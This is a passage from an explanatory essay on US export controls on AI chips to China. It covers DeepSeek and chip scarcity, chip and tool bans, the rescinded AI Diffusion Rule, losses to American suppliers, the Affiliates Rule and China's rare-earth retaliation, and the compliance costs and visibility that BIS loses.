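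Scarcity is also a doubtful explanation for DeepSeek's methods. DeepSeek's models activate only some of their parameters, but Google's researchers had published models that do this years before the controls. Developers with plenty of chips also want to save computation, since it lets them train larger models for the same money. DeepSeek's clearest response to the controls was its work on communication between chips, which was mostly a way to recover performance that Nvidia had removed from the H800.

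DeepSeek was not especially short of chips by Chinese standards. Its parent company, the investment fund High-Flyer, had built a cluster of about 10,000 A100s before the 2022 rule, and the H800 kept the full arithmetic speed of the H100. Many other Chinese developers faced the same controls without producing anything comparable, so DeepSeek's success alone is a poor guide to the effects of scarcity.

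A proper test would compare what developers achieved with what they would have achieved with more chips. Very roughly, a developer's effective computing power is

effective computing power = number of chips × efficiency

If controls cut a developer's supply from 10,000 chips to 5,000, the developer has to become twice as efficient as it would have been without them just to make up the loss. Efficiency gains it would have made anyway do not count toward that doubling.

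New methods also spread between developers. DeepSeek published its model weights and described its techniques, and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI used much of V3's design in its Kimi K2 model in 2025. American developers could read the same reports. If a published method doubles everyone's efficiency, a company with 5,000 chips gains the equivalent of 5,000 more, while one with 100,000 gains the equivalent of 100,000 more. Publication helps Chinese developers reach a given capability sooner, but it does not reduce the lead of a competitor with more chips.

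### Banning chips and banning tools

A ban on selling AI chips to China increases demand for Chinese ones. How much this helps Chinese chipmakers depends on the ban on selling chipmaking tools to China, which limits how many chips Chinese factories can make.

In an invented example, Chinese buyers want a constant 100 chips a year, and Chinese factories can initially make 40. If buyers are free to choose, they take 80 foreign chips and 20 Chinese ones. A chip ban would let domestic makers earn enough to expand to 90 chips a year within five years if they can buy foreign tools, but only to 50 if they can't.

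| Policy | Chinese chips sold at first | Total supply at first | Chinese chips sold after five years | Total supply after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 20 | 100 | 30 | 100 |
| Tool ban only | 20 | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| Chip ban only | 40 | 40 | 90 | 90 |
| Both bans | 40 | 40 | 50 | 50 |

With a chip ban alone, buyers lose 60 chips in the first year but only 10 in the fifth, and by then China has a large chip industry of its own, which is the outcome critics fear. With both bans, domestic makers still sell more than they would have without controls, but buyers get only half the chips they want. A tool ban alone keeps Chinese makers small but doesn't slow Chinese developers, who keep buying from Nvidia.

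Actual policy has come closest to imposing both bans, with gaps in each. Huawei cannot meet demand for its chips because memory and manufacturing limit its output, so when Nvidia loses another customer, Huawei's prices rise more than its sales volume. The higher prices still give Huawei more profit to invest, so the limit on output delays the benefit but does not remove it.

A tool ban also creates the same incentive one stage further up the supply chain. Chinese factories that can't buy from ASML or Applied Materials become customers for Chinese toolmakers, just as AI developers became customers for Huawei. The evidence on suppliers suggests that these toolmakers will respond by innovating more. Memory may be an early example, since Wccftech reports that the Ascend 950PR uses 128 gigabytes of memory made in China. Replacing the most advanced tools will probably take much longer than replacing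 a chip design, which is the best reason to expect a tool ban to stay effective for longer, though not forever.

Selling China a limited number of good chips, as the H200 policy was supposed to do, has the opposite trade-off. Each H200 that Alibaba installs may take a sale from Huawei, but it also immediately gives Alibaba more computing power. Whether that helps the United States depends on whether its bigger concern is China's AI developers in the next few years or China's chipmakers in the next decade. As long as Huawei can sell everything it makes, H200 sales help Alibaba a lot without taking much business from Huawei.

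### A China without controls

Without controls, Nvidia would probably have kept most of the Chinese market for several more years. Chinese developers would have had more and better chips, and perhaps stronger models. Huawei would still have had state support and some government customers, but fewer chances to improve its chips and software by working with large internet companies. SMIC could have bought better machines, so Huawei might have made better chips while selling fewer of them. Beijing might still have restricted Nvidia's chips, as it later did with the H20 and H200.

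Nobody can measure how likely this version of events was. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the October 2022 rule, and the boom that followed would have increased demand for Huawei's chips with or without controls. Economists can compare one Chinese importer with another, but they can't compare China with an otherwise identical country where Nvidia kept selling.

More time may not settle the matter. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a summary of historical research that found no "substantial evidence" that Cold War export controls had a major effect on Soviet technology. The comparison is weak because the Soviet Union traded much less with the West than China does, but it shows how long such questions can stay open.

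The evidence so far partly supports critics who say the controls have strengthened China's chip industry. US controls have helped Chinese chipmakers win customers, and have probably led them to do more research and brought them more state support. But China still has less computing power than it would have had if it could import chips freely. That would change if Chinese factories learned to make competitive chips in large numbers without foreign tools. Sales of Chinese chips abroad would be an early sign, because buyers there can usually choose Nvidia instead.

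## Who else pays for a badly placed rule?

Buyers outside China can usually buy from Nvidia, but in January 2025 the US government issued a rule that would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy. Most of the buyers affected would have had no connection to China. Harm to bystanders can come from the choice of control point, from poor drafting or from the aim itself. A government can move a duty to another company or redraft a clause, but if the aim causes the harm, it can only decide whether the aim is worth that harm.

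### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule five days before President Biden left office and gave companies until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it. The rule extended the licence requirement for advanced AI chips to the whole world and sorted countries into three tiers. Miller & Chevalier explain that the first tier was exempt, the second had a presumption of approval, and the third, which included China, had a presumption of denial. The first tier was the United States and 18 close partners. Most other countries were in the second, where the presumption applied only up to a cap.

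BIS (2025) set the caps in TPP. A second-tier country could normally receive 790 million TPP by the end of 2027:

790 million ÷ 15,832 = about 49,900 H100s

Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s per company per year needed no licence and did not count towards the cap. Large operators could also apply for one of two forms of validated status, according to Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Universal status was for companies with headquarters in the first tier and high security standards, and let them keep up to 25% of their AI computing power outside the first tier, with up to 7% in any one second-tier country. An American cloud company with a million H100s could therefore have put 70,000 in Malaysia without using any of Malaysia's cap. National status set a separate limit for each country where a company built data centres.

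The rule's two main purposes were to stop China from getting or using chips through third countries and to keep the most advanced AI work in the United States and allied countries. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) called it essential "that we do not offshore this critical technology". The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) describes the rule as an attempt to set the export and security terms for the world market in AI. Operators that wanted more chips would have had to accept American security standards.

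Nvidia and Oracle publicly opposed the rule. The European Commission objected that it limited some EU members, such as Poland in the second tier, but not others, such as Germany in the first. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance* (2025) summarises the industry's argument that the rule could weaken competitiveness and innovation. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, it also cited harm to American diplomacy in the Middle East, South Asia and Europe, according to the law firm O'Melveny (2025).

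A country cap is a poor way to stop smuggling. Suppose companies in a second-tier country want 80,000 H100s for lawful use and smugglers there want 2,000. If a cap of 50,000 reduces every order by the same proportion, lawful buyers lose about 31,200 chips and smugglers lose about 780. The cap would deny lawful buyers 40 chips for each one it kept from smugglers. Reviewing each buyer would improve the ratio, but the improvement would come from the reviews rather than the cap.

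The cap suits the other purpose better, because limiting the chips in a country directly limits how much AI work can take place there. Part of the harm to lawful buyers therefore came from the rule's aim. The drafting added to that harm in some ways and weakened the rule in others. The tiers divided the EU's single market, and the exemption for small orders would have let ten front companies buy a total of 17,000 H100s a year without a licence. Anthropic supported the rule in April 2025 but asked BIS to lower the exemption's limit and allow more chips for secure data centres in second-tier countries.

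Defenders of the rescinded rule can point out that Chinese companies could still rent large numbers of chips abroad during the 18 months between BIS's announcement and the rule of November 2026. The United States also gave up a bargaining tool for improving security in foreign data centres. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) confirms that the formal rescission ended the tiers and the validation scheme for data centres. BIS never enforced the rescinded rule, so its benefits and the damage its critics predicted both remain forecasts.

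### What American suppliers lost

The evidence on older controls is better. In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) studied American suppliers to Chinese companies that BIS had put on the Entity List or one of two related lists. They compared each affected supplier with similarly sized exporters to China in the same industry, from three years before a listing to three years after.

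For share prices, they estimated how each supplier's stock normally moved with the market and then measured the difference after a listing:

abnormal return = actual return − return predicted from the market

The study covers 250 such events between 2010 and 2022, involving 156 suppliers. The suppliers' share prices fell an average of 2.5% relative to the prediction in the 20 trading days after a listing. That comes to $857 million per supplier, or about $130 billion in all.

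| Outcome for affected suppliers | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Revenue | −8% |
| Employees | −7% |
| Total bank credit | −13%, marginally significant |
| Term loans | −47% |
| New Chinese customers | −38% to −41% |
| Lost Chinese customers that were not on the lists | +50% to +75% |
| American customers | no significant change |

Banks also charged affected suppliers higher interest margins and lent for shorter periods. The suppliers did not replace the lost business with customers in allied countries either. *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk*, by Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli, found that US mutual funds holding the suppliers' shares had lower and more volatile returns, so the effects reached ordinary savers.

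The text of the 2024 study gives a larger fall in new Chinese customers, 60 to 68%, but this seems to be an arithmetic mistake. The study converts its coefficients to percentages with the formula e^coefficient − 1, which gives −41% for a coefficient of −0.523. Leaving out the minus sign gives 69%, close to the upper published figure. The suppliers gained about 1.2 Chinese customers a year on average, so a 40% fall means roughly one fewer new customer every two years.

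The $130 billion total is also less reliable than it looks, because it multiplies the number of suppliers by an average that a few very large companies dominate. In at least a quarter of the events, the supplier's shares did better than predicted. Several suppliers often reacted to the same listing, so the 250 events are not independent. The revenue and employment results also leave out 17 suppliers whose share price did not fall most after the first listing. This may exaggerate the damage, though the study reports similar but less precise results with them included.

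Most of the data predate the AI chip rules and the boom in demand that followed. A toolmaker that loses its largest Chinese customer may have no other buyer to replace it, whereas Nvidia has had other buyers waiting. The study does not estimate the security benefits of the controls, so it cannot show whether they were worth the cost.

Some of the loss is unavoidable, because when a government blocks a sale, the seller loses it. Another part comes from the choice of control point, because the lists mainly restricted American sellers. Revenue rose by 14 to 17% at suppliers in allied countries that already sold to the listed companies. ASML, for example, kept selling machines to Chinese factories for years after American toolmakers had to stop.

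Navin Girishankar and Matt Borman of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reply to one of the study's authors in *Do Export Controls Erode the United States' Lead—Or Protect It?* They accept that controls reduce profits but argue that what matters is how American companies fare against foreign competitors. They think lost sales do less damage than foreign competitors undercutting the controls, which could let China reach the frontier faster, develop substitutes and displace American products worldwide. This is a good argument for controls that allies share, because if allies keep selling, the American supplier loses the revenue and the Chinese company still gets the technology.

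### The Affiliates Rule and China's rare earths

Until September 2025, Entity List restrictions applied only to the companies named on the list, so a listed company could buy through an unlisted subsidiary. BIS tried to close this gap with the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed companies together owned at least 50%. According to National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026), stakes of 30% and 20% held by two listed companies would be enough.

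The rule also applies down a chain of ownership. If a listed company owns half of company A, and A owns half of company B, the rule covers B, even though the listed company's share of B is only 25%. But the rule does not cover a company that is 49% owned by a listed one, even if the listed owner controls the board.

China responded with its own control point, its dominance in refining rare earths. These 17 metals are used in magnets, electronics and weapons, and estimates of China's share of refining range from about 70% to more than 90%. In October 2025, less than two weeks after the Affiliates Rule appeared, China added five rare earths to its control list. It also claimed authority over foreign products made with Chinese rare earths, as Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) explains. The United States had long claimed similar authority over foreign-made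 chips.

At the end of October, the United States and China agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule, and China suspended its new rare-earth restrictions (Mondaq, *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months*, 2026). The rule had been in force for about six weeks. Its suspension was set to end on 9 November 2026, after which the rule would return automatically (Federal Register, 2025).

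The Affiliates Rule stayed suspended. In September 2026 the governments extended the truce by two months, and on 9 November BIS published a matching extension of the suspension to 10 January 2027. China extended its own suspension to that date the same day, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Later that month, China also extended a separate pause in its restrictions on minerals bound for the United States to 27 January, as Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026) reports. BIS has neither repealed nor revised the Affiliates Rule, and Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) notes that the agency has not said whether it will change the rule before it takes effect.

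The suspension does not cover China's earlier controls, which since April 2025 have required exporters to get licences for seven other rare earths. These include dysprosium and terbium, which are used in the strong magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. Carmakers that have never sold a chip to China can therefore lose supplies because of a dispute over who may buy chips.

Retaliation is mainly a response to a rule's aim, since any rule that hurts a rival gives it a reason to respond. The Affiliates Rule's breadth made a response more likely, because it applied to all the goods the Entity List restricts, not only to AI chips, and so affected many more Chinese companies. Its defenders can reply that China had begun to restrict rare earths months earlier and might have expanded those controls anyway. Suspending the rule also shows Beijing that retaliation can work. Before the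 truce, Girishankar and Borman had warned that using export controls as bargaining chips in trade talks would diminish them.

### Costs for operators, lenders and small buyers

Some of the cost of the November 2026 rule passes from chip suppliers and data-centre operators to banks. Suppose a Malaysian operator earns $120 million a year after running costs and owes its lender $80 million a year. A Chinese-owned tenant provides 40% of those earnings. If BIS refuses a licence and the operator finds no replacement tenant, its earnings fall to $72 million and it can't pay the lender in full.

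The servers may also be worth less as security for the loan. If the operator defaults and the lender wants to sell them to another company in Malaysia, the sale would normally need a licence because it is a transfer within the country. A buyer headquartered in the United States would be exempt, subject to reporting. The lender therefore has fewer potential buyers and can expect a lower price. Dechert warns that a delayed licence could also postpone a project and make it harder to refinance.

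Katten advises lenders to check borrowers for export-control risks and make violations a possible ground for default. It also suggests disclosing the rule to investors who buy securities backed by data-centre income. Operators will probably pay for this through higher interest rates, and they will pass some of the cost on to tenants with no connection to China.

These costs come largely from the choice of control point, but they also help enforcement. A bank that fears for its loan has a reason to investigate tenants and can demand records that BIS might never see, which makes it another gatekeeper at no cost to the government. Poor drafting adds avoidable costs, because lenders can't price a loan well without knowing what happens if BIS misses the February deadline for existing rentals.

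Small local buyers pay proportionally more for a fixed-cost check. One that costs $20,000 adds 0.2% to an order worth $10 million, but 10% to one worth $200,000. In the five countries that BIS added to its licence requirement, a local company also has to wait for a licence that its American-owned competitor doesn't need. Miller & Chevalier report that BIS processed applications more slowly, on average, in 2025 and early 2026 than in the previous four years.

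BIS has a reason to favour American-owned companies, because it can inspect and punish them more easily. But the exemption depends on nationality, so an honest Malaysian start-up gets no credit for its record. An approval scheme open to local companies, like the one for chip designers, would reduce this harm. It would have to be cheap to join, or only large companies would benefit.

### Why companies turn away lawful customers

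A seller can also avoid the cost of a check by refusing the customer. Suppose it earns 10 cents on each dollar of sales. If it serves a barred customer, it has a 50% chance of being caught and fined twice the value of the sale. Let *q* be the chance that a given customer is barred:

expected fine per dollar = q × 0.5 × $2 = q dollars

The seller loses money on average if *q* is above 10%. If 12 of 100 similar customers are barred, it will refuse all 100, including the 88 lawful ones. It gives up its profit on them but pays nothing for the harm it does to their businesses.

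Checking customers can change the seller's decision. If a check costs 3 cents per dollar and reduces *q* from 12% to 2%, the seller earns 10 − 3 − 2 = 5 cents and will serve the customers who pass. On a small order, the same check might cost 15 cents per dollar, so the seller will refuse the order without running it.

The Affiliates Rule would strengthen this incentive. An exporter could be liable even if it did not know who owned its customer, and the government's screening list would no longer name every restricted company. National Law Review's *BIS Affiliates Rule Suspension Extended but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) says an exporter might need a licence if it knew that a listed company owned part of a customer but couldn't determine the share. Mondaq's *Ignorance Is Not Bliss* (2026) advises exporters with doubtful customers to decide whether to "seek a license or end the relationship".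 It adds that BIS may refuse the licence, so they should plan to wind down that business anyway.

BIS estimated that suspending the rule would reduce licence applications by 245 in a year. That could mean few sales were affected, but the figure excludes customers whom exporters would have dropped without applying.

The New York Fed study is the best evidence that companies do this. Affected suppliers lost more Chinese customers that were not on any list, and gained fewer new ones. Crosignani and colleagues suggest that the suppliers feared resale to a listed company or expected more controls. But the data don't show who ended each relationship, and some Chinese customers may have left because they no longer trusted American suppliers.

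Excessive caution is mostly a drafting problem, because it depends on who the law holds responsible for mistakes. A government could protect sellers that carry out specified checks, set deadlines for licence decisions, and let refused customers prove their ownership once to a public body. But smugglers would learn which documents the checks require and forge them. A law that punishes only knowing violations, on the other hand, gives sellers a reason not to ask questions. Strict liability is easier to justify if honest buyers have a quick way to clear their names.

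### What BIS can no longer see

When an American supplier loses a customer, BIS may lose information as well. The supplier's export records and licence applications show what the customer buys and where it goes. If the customer switches to a Chinese supplier, as many listed companies in the New York Fed study did, BIS has to rely on intelligence or outside estimates. The same is true of computing power:

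| How a Chinese company gets computing power | What BIS can learn routinely |
|---|---|
| Buys American chips under licence | Buyer, quantity, security measures and certain remote users |
| Rents abroad under licence | Operator, tenant and amount of computing power |
| Rents abroad below the limit | Little about the tenant, unless BIS asks for the supplier's records |
| Buys smuggled chips | Nothing until somebody discovers them |
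| Buys Chinese chips | Nothing from sellers |

A ban that moves a company down this table may reduce its computing power but make what remains harder to monitor. Most of this loss of visibility comes from the ban's aim, because a government that denies a company chips can't also use chip sales to monitor it. The control point also matters, because a limit on each data centre, rather than on each tenant's total rentals, encourages tenants to split their demand into amounts that BIS does not see.

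The best reply is that BIS saw little of the rental market before November 2026 either. Suppliers must now keep records of a data centre's customer checks, and these records give BIS evidence it previously lacked. Information also has limited value if the government won't act on it, since knowing how many chips a military laboratory rents does not reduce what the laboratory can do with them.

How much BIS learns from the new rule will depend partly on how many licences it grants. An operator that expects approval has a reason to apply and describe its tenants. If BIS refuses nearly every application, operators will stop applying, and their Chinese tenants will look for computing power where nobody has to report it.
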